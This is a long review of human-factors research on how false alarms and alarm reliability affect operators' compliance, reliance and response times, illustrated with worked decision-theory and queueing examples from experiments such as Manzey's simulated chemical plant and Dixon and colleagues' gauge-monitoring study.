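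People may also respond to a few alarms to find out whether the detector has improved. *Introducing a Method for Calculating the Allocation of Attention* makes this point about choice experiments, where occasionally trying the worse option is a reasonable way to check whether conditions have changed. Such checks make even more sense at work, where an operator who ignores every alarm may never discover that engineers have fixed the sensor. But again, this cannot justify matching in the plant experiment, because participants learned nothing from responding during the test.

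The foraging account depends on whether the danger persists. In the plant simulation, a container stayed at the inspection station for five seconds and then moved on, so there was nothing to gain by coming back later. A slow leak is more like the uncollected food, because it stays and gets worse. The longer an operator has gone without looking, the more a response is worth, so responding to some alarms could be a sensible way to divide their time.

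Practice also pushed response rates in the plant experiment towards zero at the lowest PPV and towards 100% at the highest, so it seems to have similar effects in both settings. Ellerby and Tunney's result on stated probabilities fits the suggestion that extreme responding was common in the plant experiment because participants knew the alarm's exact performance.

In a guessing game, maximizing means winning more often, but when most alarms are false, the most accurate policy is to ignore them all. Training feedback that counts every mistake equally, like the buzzer in the plant experiment's practice session, could therefore teach operators to miss every danger. To avoid this, training would have to make a miss count for as much as it does at work.

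### A compromise or a mistake

Manzey and colleagues suggest that participants who responded to some alarms at low PPVs were reluctant to ignore them, and chose matching as "a kind of compromise" between the alarms and the other task. This sounds reasonable, but reluctance to miss a danger is not enough to produce matching. Someone who privately considers a miss three times as bad as a needless response has a threshold of 25%, so they should respond to every alarm at a PPV of 30% and to none at 10%.

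Responding to only some alarms does make sense if responding is more disruptive at some moments than at others. Suppose that in a quiet moment c is 1 and L is 4, which gives a threshold of 20%. In a busy moment, any response also interrupts work worth 1, so c rises to 2, L falls to 3, and the threshold becomes 40%. If the PPV is 30%, the operator should respond in quiet moments and ignore the alarm in busy ones. An operator who is busy half the time would respond to half the alarms.

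That policy is rational, but it is not probability matching, because the response rate depends on how busy the operator is and would equal the PPV only by coincidence. The policy also cannot justify responding to alarms in the plant experiment at PPVs of 0.1 and 0.3, if people cared only about points. The threshold there was a PPV of 0.5 even for a response that took no time, so responding was not worthwhile even when the operator had nothing else to do.

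These participants may have cared about more than points. When people in a later experiment could check the containers, they were more willing to risk a needless response than a miss, even though the penalties were equal. If these participants privately gave misses enough extra weight, and their workload varied from moment to moment, a mixed strategy could have been their best choice. They would then probably have skipped alarms mainly when they were busy with an order, but average response rates cannot show whether they did.

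Matching is better explained as a mistake than as a compromise between tasks, because that explanation needs fewer assumptions. Far more of Koehler and James's students matched than maximized, even though they had no second task to protect and no reason to fear one wrong guess more than another. But if matching were only a mistake, people would respond at a rate equal to the PPV, and the people with mixed strategies in the plant experiment responded 10 to 17 percentage points more often than that. The most plausible account is that some people start from the intuition that they should respond about as often as alarms are true, then respond somewhat more often because they are uneasy about missing a danger.

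### Setting a threshold for people who match

If operators will not respond to every alarm, a designer may do better to sound fewer of them. Roulston and Smith modelled this for weather warnings. In their simplest model, the forecast probability is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and forecasters warn whenever it exceeds a threshold w. If everyone complied and protection cost almost nothing, the best threshold would be close to zero. When Roulston and Smith instead assumed that the share of people who comply equals w, the best threshold rose to about 58%, close to the 60% that the UK's national weather service used for its early warnings of severe weather.

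Their assumption is harsher than matching. In this model, the PPV of the warnings is (1 + w)/2, because the probabilities behind them are spread evenly between w and 1. If people matched, this would also be their response rate. The warnings would cover a share 1 − w² of the expected losses, so the share of losses that people prevented would be

$$(1-w^2) \times \frac{1+w}{2}$$

People who match would prevent the largest share of losses, about 59%, when the warning threshold w is one third. They would prevent 50% if forecasters warned every time.

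The model overestimates the benefit of a higher threshold for most real dangers, because forecasters are seldom confident that a rare event will happen. Roulston and Smith allowed for this and assumed that people were quite intolerant of false alarms. They found that raising the threshold then reduced expected costs by less than 5%, because such people respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can rarely give.

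## How false alarms and workload slow responses

People often respond late to alarms. A nurse may finish with one patient before checking another's monitor, and a pilot may steady the aircraft before turning to a warning light. A count of responses does not distinguish late ones from immediate ones, although a late response to a fast-moving danger can be as bad as none.

### Cancelled threats

The experiments in Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* treated a false alarm as a cancelled threat. The experimenters warned people that they would receive an electric shock, cancelled the shock, and then announced a second, similar threat. If the cancellation made warnings less credible, people should be less afraid the second time and less inclined to protect themselves. The book's term "false alarm effect" covers both changes.

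In some of these experiments, participants could take protective action at any time during the three minutes of successive warnings (A, B and C) before the shock. Most of those who acted did so immediately after Warning A. Breznitz thought the timing of this decision might explain how fear and protective action were related, so the next experiment's instructions restricted when people could decide.

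It is a little surprising that people acted so early, because waiting for Warning C would have protected them just as well and would have saved them the effort if the experimenters had cancelled the threat in the meantime. Perhaps acting at once was a relief. False alarms probably had little effect on how quickly people responded in this procedure. If nearly everyone who acts does so at the first warning, a loss of credibility will mainly reduce the number of people who act.

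Fear is also harder to interpret than a response time. In 1971, Hess and Breznitz had 96 people wait six minutes for an unavoidable shock and measured their fear by heart rate. Half of them also did another stressful task, which started after four minutes and ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. These people relaxed when the task ended, and their heart rates showed less fear of the shock than those of the people who had only waited. They had no reason to doubt that the shock was coming, so a drop in heart rate does not by itself show that someone has stopped believing a warning.

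Hess and Breznitz also describe fear during such a wait as U-shaped, rising when the threat is first announced and again as it gets close. A study comparing fear before and after a false alarm therefore has to measure it at the same points in the wait. It also needs a control group, since a second threat may be less frightening simply because the situation is familiar.

### Quick and slow responses to the same warning

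In Getty and colleagues' preliminary experiment, which rewarded both accurate tracking and quick responses to warnings, participants responded quickly when PPV was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At middle-to-low PPVs, response times fell into a quick cluster and a slow one, with few in between.

An average response time is misleading when response times fall into two clusters. Suppose half the responses take 1 second and half take 11. The average is 6 seconds, but half the responses would be too late for a danger that allows 8 seconds.

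Getty and colleagues concluded that participants' strategies were "essentially optimal" for the costs and benefits of the experiment. On this account, people responded slowly to unreliable warnings because doing so was to their advantage. In probability matching, by contrast, many people respond in a way that loses them points.

### When it pays to wait

The pattern makes sense if an immediate response interrupts something. Suppose stopping work right now costs k points more than stopping at the next convenient moment, which is d seconds away. If the alarm is true, each second of delay costs m points. If it is false, the delay costs nothing. The expected cost of waiting is PPV × m × d, so the operator should respond at once whenever

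$$PPV > \frac{k}{m \times d}$$

Suppose an interruption loses 6 points, each second of delay in answering a true alarm loses 2 points, and the next convenient moment is 10 seconds away. Responding immediately is then better than waiting if the alarm has more than a 30% chance of being true. An alarm that is true half the time therefore warrants an immediate response, while one that is true a tenth of the time can wait.

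This threshold is different from the threshold for responding at all. Operators can consider an alarm credible enough to respond to, but not enough to interrupt their current work immediately. In that case, the PPV determines only how much of that work they finish first.

In a tracking task, an interruption presumably costs less when the cursor is near the middle of the target than when it is drifting out. Suppose that half the time an interruption costs 4 points, which makes the threshold 20%, and half the time it costs 10 points, which makes it 50%. If an immediate response takes 1 second and a delayed one takes 11, the best policy gives these response times:

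| PPV | At an easy moment | At an awkward moment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 seconds | 11 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 35% | 1 second | 11 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 70% | 1 second | 1 second | 1 second |

These invented numbers reproduce the pattern that Getty and colleagues observed, with two clusters in the middle. But a group in which some people always responded quickly to a doubtful warning and others always responded slowly would produce the same pattern. As with response rates, distinguishing these two possibilities requires looking at each person's responses separately.

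"Essentially optimal" should not be given too much weight, because quick and slow responses lose almost the same number of points near the threshold, so almost any behaviour there is close to optimal. In the first example, at a PPV of 35%, responding immediately loses 6 points on average and waiting loses 7. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would lose, on average, only half a point more per alarm than someone who always responded immediately. Behaviour at high and low PPVs is a better test, and participants did respond quickly at high PPVs and slowly at low ones, as the payoffs required.

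If people do weigh interruptions against delays in this way, the PPV at which responses become slow would depend on the payoffs. Doubling the penalty for each second of delay in the first example would lower the threshold from 30% to 15%. A cut-off from a laboratory task is therefore a poor guide to a workplace where interruptions are more disruptive or delays less harmful.

The formula also assumes that harm grows steadily with time, but many real dangers do all their damage at once, at some deadline. If the deadline is a minute away, an operator can safely spend 10 seconds finishing other work, whatever the PPV. Waiting becomes dangerous when operators misjudge the deadline or apply a habit of waiting learned from slow dangers to a fast one.

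### Delayed, ignored or unnoticed

An operator who does nothing for ten seconds after an alarm may be delaying a response, have decided to ignore the alarm, or not have noticed it. These causes need different remedies. A louder alarm would help an operator who didn't notice it, but would do little for one who heard it and doubted it.

In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, a resident of Carnation, where the warning siren had repeatedly gone off by mistake, said that if it sounded that day she would probably feel a rush of panic but would wait and try to find out whether it was real. The false alarms seem to have changed what she would do more than what she would feel. This is only one person's prediction about herself, but it shows why measuring people's fear is not a substitute for measuring what they do.

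When people have little time to respond, a delayed response can be mistaken for an ignored alarm. In the simulated chemical plant, each container moved on after five seconds. A participant might mean to respond to every red light but always finish the current subtraction problem first. If the problem is equally likely to need anything from 0 to 10 more seconds, half of the responses will come too late. The experimenters would record a response rate of 50%, which at a PPV of 0.5 would look like probability matching.

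Participants probably did not often run out of time before responding. They responded to almost all alarms at PPVs of 0.7 and 0.9, so five seconds was enough for people who wanted to respond. But some people in the groups with lower PPVs may have put off responding and run out of time. A longer deadline would show how many, because it would raise their response rates but not those of people who had decided to ignore the alarm.

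Fatigue can also slow responses, but a tired operator should become slower over a shift even when the alarm is always right, and should get worse at the main task too. An operator who delays because they doubt the alarm is protecting the main task, so their performance on it should not decline. In the plant experiment, the groups that ignored more alarms completed more chemical orders, which a deliberate choice explains much better than tiredness does.

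Failing to notice an alarm is hard to separate from doubting it, because doubt can cause inattention. Someone who has learned that a warning light is usually wrong has less reason to look at it. A sound is harder to miss than a light in the corner of a display, so an experiment could compare responses to each. If unreliable alarms slowed responses to lights much more, inattention would be a likely reason. Asking people immediately afterwards whether there had been an alarm would also help show whether they had noticed it.

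### Busy operators

Workload can slow responses in at least two ways. A busy operator may be less likely to notice an alarm, and may also have more to lose by interrupting other work to respond. The second effect raises k in the formula above, and so raises the PPV an alarm needs to get an immediate response.

This predicts that extra work will matter most for alarms of middling reliability. Suppose a harder main task doubles the cost of an interruption from 6 points to 12, which moves the threshold from 30% to 60%:

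| PPV | Easier main task | Harder main task |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Wait | Wait |
| 50% | Respond at once | Wait |
| 75% | Respond at once | Respond at once |

People respond more slowly only to the alarm with a PPV of 50%. If the harder task instead made them overlook alarms, they should respond more slowly at all three PPVs. An experiment has to vary both workload and PPV to distinguish these explanations.

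Bliss varied both, using alarms at the same three PPVs and two main tasks from a standard battery of performance tests. Task difficulty had a modest overall effect on the students' responses, but its effect could still be large at some PPVs. In the table above, the harder task delays the response to the 50% alarm by 10 seconds, but the delay averages only about 3 seconds over equal numbers of all three alarms.

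Two laboratory tasks cover a narrow range of workloads. A student who neglects a test for a few seconds loses a little accuracy, but a controller separating several aircraft may be unable to look away at all. The modest effect of workload in these tasks is therefore weak evidence that it matters little in a control room. When people can check whether an alarm is true, workload also affects whether they do.

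False alarms add to workload themselves, because each one takes time. They can therefore slow responses even if the operator believes every alarm. Suppose alarms arrive at random, each takes two minutes to deal with, and the operator handles them in order. If D is the time each alarm takes and b is the share of the operator's time that alarms take up, the average wait before the operator gets to a new alarm is a standard result from queueing theory:

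$$\frac{b \times D}{2(1-b)}$$

With three true alarms an hour and no false ones, alarms take up 10% of the operator's time, and the average wait is about 7 seconds. Adding nine false alarms an hour raises the operator's workload to 40% and the average wait to 40 seconds. With 21 false alarms an hour, the workload is 80% and the average wait is four minutes.

The delay grows much faster than the number of alarms. Doubling the total from 12 an hour to 24 makes the average wait six times as long. Mistrust does not cause this delay, so training operators to take every alarm seriously would not shorten it. An operator who skips the least credible alarms gets to the rest sooner, and may therefore respond faster to real dangers than one who checks every alarm, provided that few of the skipped alarms are true.

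The calculation includes only work caused by alarms. An operator with other duties will be even slower, and one who can tell which alarms are urgent can handle those first. In dual-task experiments, researchers can separate delay caused by workload from delay caused by mistrust by keeping the total number of alarms constant while they change the share that are true. If low-PPV groups also get more alarms, they may respond slowly just because they are busier.

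### Whether a run of true alarms restores trust

If people delay because they doubt an alarm, they should speed up again once they learn that it has become more reliable. How soon this happens depends on how they judge reliability. Suppose an operator responds immediately only if at least 40% of alarms seem to be true, and has heard 20 alarms, of which 5 were true. If the operator weighs all past alarms equally, five true alarms in a row will raise the estimate from 25% to 40%. If the operator had instead heard 200 alarms, of which 50 were true, the same increase would take 50 true alarms in a row.

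Someone who judges only by the last 20 alarms would need about four true ones to regain trust, however long their history with the alarm. They would also lose trust after a few false ones. If people who have worked with the same alarm for years count their whole experience, an hour-long experiment may make recovery look easier than it is for them.

A proper test needs to change the PPV partway through and then track each person's response times. Whether the experimenters told people about the change would also matter, since people who ignore most alarms get little feedback and may not notice it.

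People who respond late still get feedback, but it may be biased. Some real problems go away by themselves, and an operator who arrives afterward will probably count the alarm as false. Suppose half of all alarms are true, but 30% of the real problems disappear before the operator looks. Only 35% of alarms will then seem true. If the operator responds immediately only when at least 40% of alarms seem true, they will keep responding late and won't find out that half are true.

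This is one reason to tell operators why an alarm was false. Breznitz devoted a chapter of *Cry Wolf* to attempts to restore credibility by explaining the causes of false alarms. In principle, an explanation should help most if it gives operators a reason to disregard their past experience. An operator who knows that a technician has replaced a faulty sensor can disregard the old sensor's false alarms, and doesn't need dozens of true alarms before trusting the new one. Explaining when false alarms tend to occur, such as in wet weather, would also let operators respond quickly at other times. Telling them only that the detector is set to err on the side of caution should not speed up their responses, because it gives them no reason to expect fewer false alarms.

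## Whether false alarms do more harm than missed events

Lowering an alarm's threshold replaces some misses with false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how each error affects the operator. In Meyer's analysis, someone who hears an alarm needs to know only how often alarms are true (PPV), and someone who hears nothing needs to know only how often silence is correct (NPV). False alarms should therefore reduce compliance (the tendency to act on an alarm) but not reliance (the tendency to do nothing while it is silent). Misses should reduce reliance but not compliance.

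The rival view is that false alarms make people less willing both to respond to alarms and to trust the system when it is silent. After many false alarms, people may conclude that the whole system is poor and start checking on it even when no alarm sounds. A low alarm threshold would then lose much of its appeal, because designers accept false alarms partly so that operators can concentrate on other work while the system is silent.

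### Alarms with only one kind of error

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) directly compared false alarms and missed events in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a report that became a journal article in 2007. They gave 32 undergraduates a joystick tracking task and a deliberately hard-to-read gauge to monitor. Each 30-second trial had a new target value and permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. Participants had to press a key if the gauge went outside the range, which it did in half the trials.

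After 20 practice trials, each participant completed 80 more. One group of eight had no alarm, and the other three groups had these alarms (the PPV and NPV are calculated from the counts):

| Alarm | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| False-alarm-prone | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 56% | 100% |
| Miss-prone | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 56% |

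Both imperfect alarms were right in 60% of trials, and participants knew in advance which kind of error to expect. The averages were:

| | No alarm | Perfect | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error before any failure or alarm | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Seconds to report a failure, all trials | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to report a failure after a true alarm | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

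The text of the 2006 report reverses the first two tracking figures, but this must be a mistake, because the text also says that tracking was better with the perfect alarm.

Misses had the effect Meyer predicted. Participants with the miss-prone alarm tracked worse than those with the perfect one, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. But when the alarm sounded, they responded just as quickly.

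With false alarms, participants took about four times as long to respond to true alarms as they did with the perfect alarm. False alarms also more than doubled the tracking error, which was measured only in the first few seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. Since this alarm never missed a failure, participants could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Dixon and colleagues concluded that compliance and reliance are not entirely independent, and that false alarms do more harm overall than misses. The evidence for greater harm comes from the gauge task, where the false-alarm group was slower and less accurate than the miss-prone group. The two groups did not differ statistically significantly in tracking.

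### Why people might watch the gauge during silence

Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons why false alarms reduced reliance. The false-alarm group heard 72 alarms and the miss-prone group only 8, so the interruptions themselves may have disrupted tracking. People also notice false alarms more easily than misses, so they may come to distrust the whole system. Alternatively, participants may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for checking the next alarm.

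The experiment's design makes this last explanation plausible. In the false-alarm group, an alarm sounded in 90% of trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, and almost half of these alarms were false. Participants who had already read the new target and range had less to work out when the alarm came, so they had a good reason to look at the gauge even if they trusted the silence completely.

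Participants' responses on trials with neither a failure nor an alarm fit this account. The false-alarm group correctly reported no failure on 92% of these trials, compared with 93% for the perfect-alarm group and 82% for the miss-prone group, although each participant had only eight such trials. False alarms therefore hardly affected reliance if it means not acting while the alarm is silent, but greatly reduced it if it means not looking.

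The effect should be much weaker in a workplace where alarms are hours apart if people were mainly preparing for the next alarm, but it could persist there if they distrusted the whole system.

### One kind of trust or several

Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that a single kind of trust could also produce their results. Suppose misses lower trust a little, false alarms lower it a lot, and compliance suffers only when trust is very low. Misses would then reduce only reliance, and false alarms would reduce both reliance and compliance.

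Ruling out this account requires a case in which compliance and reliance move in opposite directions. Take two imaginary alarms:

| | Compliance | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm A | 70% | 90% |
| Alarm B | 95% | 60% |

If a single level of trust determined both behaviours, and more trust never reduced either, the more trusted alarm would score at least as high as the other in both columns. Instead, each alarm scores higher in one column. State-trace analysis looks for this pattern by plotting one behaviour against the other across many conditions. If the points lie on a single rising curve, one process is enough to explain them.

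Rice's *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (2009) took up this question with state-trace analysis. In a companion paper, *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Rice and Hunt (2009) describe participants searching images for enemy targets, as a drone operator might. An automated aid gave a recommendation before each image, and the researchers varied how often it was wrong and whether its errors were false alarms or misses. Of the four models they compared, only a multiple-process model fitted the results, and they call this evidence conclusive.

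Dixon and colleagues' own figures show a small version of the same pattern. The false-alarm group agreed with fewer true alarms than the miss-prone group (93% versus 100%) but with more correct silences (92% versus 82%). Both differences were statistically significant.

However, even if several processes are involved, they may not be independent. A person could judge an alarm and its silence separately, yet trust both less after a run of false alarms. Rice's conclusion is evidence against a single level of trust, but it does not show that false alarms have no effect on reliance.

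### Varying PPV and NPV separately

Each of Dixon and colleagues' imperfect alarms made only one kind of error, which is unusual. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, used cues that made both. Sixty students searched for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits, each visible for two seconds. Before each grid appeared, a red or green cue indicated whether it contained a 3. Two groups had cues with the same PPV but different NPVs (0.75 or 0.95), and another two had cues with the same NPV but different PPVs. All the students also did the task without cues, so the researchers could measure how far the cues shifted their judgements.

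Changing the NPV had no significant effect on compliance, as Meyer had predicted, but changing the PPV did affect reliance. Green cues made participants less inclined to report a 3 when the PPV was 0.95 but had no detectable effect when it was 0.75, although they were right 90% of the time in both groups. The calculated miss rate was even slightly lower for the detector with the lower PPV, at about 8% compared with 11%.

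Compared with Dixon and colleagues' study, this is better evidence that false alarms reduce reliance. Participants could not have been preparing to check an alarm, because the cue came before the image. False alarms were also no easier to notice than misses, since every trial had a visible cue and feedback on the answer. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing a target than of reporting one that isn't there. If so, any doubt about the system would affect reliance first.

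Wiczorek and Meyer tested this idea in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016) by changing how serious the task seemed. They told some of their 72 students that they were screening for cancer and others that they were sorting two types of tissue. Participants won or lost 10 points per decision and could spend 2 points to see an image again. When the cues were prone to false alarms, students who were told they were screening for cancer re-checked both kinds of cue much more often. The cancer story made little difference with the other cues.

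Participants also re-checked "no target" cues more than "target" cues, even when the two were equally accurate, which fits a fear of misses. But the experiment doesn't establish that false alarms and misses affect the two kinds of re-checking differently, because the interaction that would show this was not statistically significant.

In Manzey and colleagues' simulated chemical plant, by contrast, reliance stayed high even when 90% of alarms were false. Those participants couldn't inspect the containers, so distrusting a green light would have meant sending containers for rework at random. Wiczorek and colleagues' participants could use the image instead. False alarms may therefore reduce reliance mainly when people have other information to use.

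### The case for accepting more false alarms

Wickens and Colcombe were more favourable to false alarms. Their first experiment used the higher of the two collision-alert thresholds described earlier, which gave as many false alarms as misses. The second used the lower one, which gave four false alarms for every miss, and tested twelve other student pilots. The alert was either a red border around the traffic display or a synthesised voice repeating "conflict". Pilots responded by clicking on the other aircraft to indicate which way it should turn. The tracking task was sometimes unstable, which almost doubled the tracking error.

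With the lower threshold, average tracking error fell from 274 to 245, as one would expect if pilots worried less about misses and watched the traffic less. The pilots also became much better at distinguishing conflicts from harmless aircraft. Their sensitivity, measured as d′, rose from 1.89 to 3.38, while the binary detector's rose only from 1.33 to 1.54. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of the pilots' improvement.

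The evidence that compliance fell is weak, although the paper's summary reports a drop. Response times averaged about nine seconds and did not differ significantly between the two experiments. The lower threshold slowed responses when tracking was stable, but not when it was unstable. For true alerts from the binary alarm, compliance rose. A strong cry-wolf effect would have been surprising anyway, because this alarm's PPV fell only from 78% to 72%.

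In the first experiment, spoken alerts helped pilots detect conflicts without harming their tracking. In the second, pilots responded slightly faster to spoken alerts than to visual ones but tracked slightly worse, and both differences were only marginally significant. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that sounds disrupt other work more as they become more frequent.

The improvement in tracking is also less certain than the p-value of 0.05 reported by Wickens and Colcombe suggests, because a standard comparison of two groups of twelve gives about 0.09 for the same test statistic. Colcombe's 2006 dissertation on the same kind of cockpit display, *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, reached the opposite conclusion. According to its abstract, higher false-alarm rates led to worse tracking and less accurate working memory.

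A lower alarm threshold could plausibly help or harm the operator's other work, because it lets the operator spend less time watching for events the alarm misses but adds false alarms that take time to check. In Wickens and Colcombe's task, the lower threshold added six false alarms in about 13 minutes. If each took five seconds to check, they would take 30 seconds in total, which pilots could recover by spending 4% less of their time watching the traffic. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the false-alarm-prone alarm produced 32 false alarms in 40 minutes, and each required some mental arithmetic to check. Zhao (2019) reviewed two driving studies and judged that misses seemed to harm the driver's other tasks more than false alarms did.

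### Four false alarms for every miss

Wickens and Colcombe took their results as support for a low threshold, with four false alarms for every miss. They warned against extending this to alarms with a much lower PPV. A ratio of false alarms to misses is hard to apply elsewhere, because it does not determine how often an alarm is true. If a detector has hit rate H and gives r false alarms for every miss, then

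$$PPV = \frac{H}{H + r(1-H)}$$

When an alarm system produces four false alarms for every missed event, its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its alarms that are correct, is about 72% if it detects 91% of events but only 20% if it detects 50%.

The ratio of false alarms to misses also depends on how common the danger is. If only 1 in 100 of the aircraft in Wickens and Colcombe's study were a real conflict, the same detector at the same threshold would give more than 500 false alarms for every miss. To keep the ratio at four with the same hit rate, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.35% instead of 47%.

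### Alarms that miss dangers

With Dixon and colleagues' miss-prone alarm, participants did most of the monitoring themselves and so found about 95% of the failures that the alarm missed. They reported failures about as quickly as people with no alarm, but their average tracking error was higher.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where people looked while they flew a simulated drone, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) reports that people in that experiment with a 60% accurate, miss-prone alarm looked at the monitored gauges more than people with no alarm, but still did worse at detecting failures. Dixon and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that false alarms also led people to look at the gauges.

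When an alarm seldom misses anything, people stop looking for events themselves. Onnasch and colleagues describe an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo with systems that were 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable. The more reliable the system was, the fewer of its misses participants noticed, and this effect persisted through three sessions of about 100 minutes each.

The person and the alarm together can still do better. If an alarm catches a share H of dangers and the operator catches a share h of the rest, together they catch

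$$H + (1-H)h$$

Suppose one alarm catches 87% of dangers, and its wary operator finds 80% of those it misses. Together they catch 97.4%. If another alarm catches 99.7% and its complacent operator finds only 20% of those it misses, together they catch about 99.8%.

### The 70% figure

*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) synthesised about 20 studies. According to Onnasch and colleagues' summary, the joint performance of people and their aids rose linearly with the aid's reliability. When reliability was below about 70% (95% confidence interval 65% to 75%), people did worse than with no aid.

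A poor aid can be worse than none, even though people could always ignore it. Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on such an aid when they would do better without it. Checking its output also takes time that they could spend on the task.

"Reliability" in this figure means overall accuracy, the share of all events that the aid classifies correctly, so 70% is not a minimum PPV. Accuracy and PPV can differ greatly when dangers are rare. The detector in the first section's worked example was 99% accurate but had a PPV of 9%. If the danger occurs once in 1,000 events, a device that never sounds is 99.9% accurate even though it misses every danger.

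The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the reliability at which aids, on average, go from harming performance to helping it. Results vary a good deal around the average trend, so an aid above 75% may not help. In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, the weaker cues were correct about 81% of the time by calculation, yet in the last two blocks participants did hardly better with them than without them (a d′ of 1.46 compared with 1.41).

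The kind of error matters as well, and a single cut-off for accuracy cannot capture it. Dixon and colleagues' two imperfect alarms were both 60% accurate. People with the false-alarm-prone one detected failures significantly more slowly and less accurately than people with no alarm. People with the miss-prone one were not significantly worse on either measure, although their tracking seems to have suffered.

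Onnasch and colleagues tested the 70% figure with miss-prone alarms. In a simulated flight task, 65 students monitored engine gauges while doing two other tasks. One group had no alarm, and the others had alarms that caught 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75% of critical events. All four alarms improved monitoring performance, and the best alarm helped most. But participants with the worst alarm had to put more effort into monitoring, and their relative performance on one of the other tasks declined.

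This is only a limited test of the 70% figure. The lowest value, 68.75%, lies well inside the original confidence interval. That value is also a hit rate, and these alarms never went off falsely, so their overall accuracy must have been higher. The result suggests that an alarm can miss almost a third of dangers and still help people find them, though their performance on other work suffers somewhat.

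## What changes when people can check the raw data

Operators have no other information against which to check some alarms. Manzey and colleagues mention remote smoke detectors and icing alerts in cockpits. In many other workplaces, the operator can compare an alarm with a gauge, a camera picture or the patient in the bed. Besides complying with the alarm or ignoring it, the operator can then first check whether it is true.

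Manzey and colleagues describe the response to an alarm as a two-stage decision, citing *The Complexity of Signal Detection*, a paper on air traffic control alerts by Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008). In the first stage, the operator complies at once if the alarm seems reliable enough and ignores it if it seems too unreliable. Otherwise, the operator checks the raw data and then makes a second, better-informed decision. Clark and Bustamante, who studied alarms in integrated displays, describe a simpler first stage, in which the operator either acknowledges the alarm and looks for more information or ignores it.

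In both versions, an alarm that the operator ignores never reaches the second stage, however clear the raw data are.

### When a check is worth the time

A check takes time from other work. Let v be the cost of that time, with c and L again the costs of a needless response and a missed danger. If a check always gives the right answer, the average cost per alarm is (1 − PPV) × c for complying, PPV × L for ignoring, and v for checking. Checking is therefore the cheapest choice when

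$$\frac{v}{L} < PPV < 1 - \frac{v}{c}$$

If an operator loses 4 points for either a miss or a needless response and 1 point for a check, they should check alarms with a PPV between 25% and 75%, ignore less reliable ones and comply with more reliable ones. If a check loses them 2 points, checking is never better than the better of ignoring and complying. If a check loses them 1 point but a miss loses them 76, checking is worthwhile for any PPV between about 1% and 75%.

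In the simulated chemical plant, checking the raw data took about eight seconds. In the first experiment, which had no checks, participants in the groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less completed a chemical order about every ten seconds. Each order earned 1.5 points, so they could earn about 1.2 points in the time a check took, whereas either mistake lost them four points.

Given what they gave up for each check, participants should have checked alarms at a PPV of 0.5, ignored them at 0.1 and complied with them at 0.9. At 0.3 and 0.7, checking would have been about as good as not checking. Manzey and colleagues expected the same general pattern, with the most checks at 0.5 and the fewest at the extremes.

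### Early experiments

Gérard and Manzey reported in 2010 that access to raw data can weaken the cry-wolf effect. Bustamante studied a similar kind of help, "task-critical information", in *A signal detection analysis of the effects of workload, task-critical and likelihood information* (2005), using an alarm that was true only 18% of the time. Participants did a complex main task alongside an alarm task, and the experiment varied whether they received this information.

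Access to the raw data helped people distinguish true alarms from false ones, but only with a binary alarm. It made no difference with an alarm that already indicated how likely the danger was. Access to the data also made people less likely to respond when workload was low.

Once people can check the raw data, their response rate is a poor measure of the cry-wolf effect. At a PPV of 18%, someone who recognised every false alarm would respond to only 18% of alarms and miss no real ones. A lower response rate could therefore reflect either accurate checking or a cry-wolf effect, so experimenters need to record which alarms people dismissed without checking the data.

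### The plant with an eight-second check

Manzey and colleagues recorded this in their second experiment. They assigned 80 students to five groups of 16, with the same PPVs as before. To check a container, a participant clicked a button, chose the container from a list and waited two seconds for a coloured image of its heat distribution. The image always showed correctly whether the container was faulty. Participants could not work on chemical orders during a check, and they still had only five seconds to start the check before the container moved on.

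Checking was the most common response to alarms in every group except the one with a PPV of 0.9. Nobody ignored nearly all alarms, even when 90% of them were false. At PPVs of 0.1 and 0.3, only two of the 32 participants ignored more than half the alarms in the second block. In the first experiment, 12 of the 23 participants at these PPVs had ignored nearly all alarms.

Participants who could check the raw data ignored fewer alarms in the second block than in the first, even though those in the 0.1 group had by then seen dozens of containers that turned out to be fine. Without checks, practice had the opposite effect at the lowest PPV, where participants responded to fewer alarms in the second block.

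When 90% of alarms were correct (a PPV of 0.9), people mostly complied without checking the raw data. Five of the 16 participants did so for nearly every alarm in the second block. The other 11 complied directly with a substantial share of alarms and checked the data before responding to the rest.

The table compares the share of correct responses to alarms with the best that anyone could expect without checking, by ignoring every alarm at low PPVs or complying with every alarm at high ones:

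| PPV | Correct responses in the experiment | Best policy without checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 82% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 90% |

People made better decisions with the less reliable alarms because they checked more of them. At a PPV of 0.9, they did slightly worse than they would have by complying with every alarm. Since a check always led to the right response, they must have left at least about 4% of these alarms unanswered, perhaps because they ran out of time.

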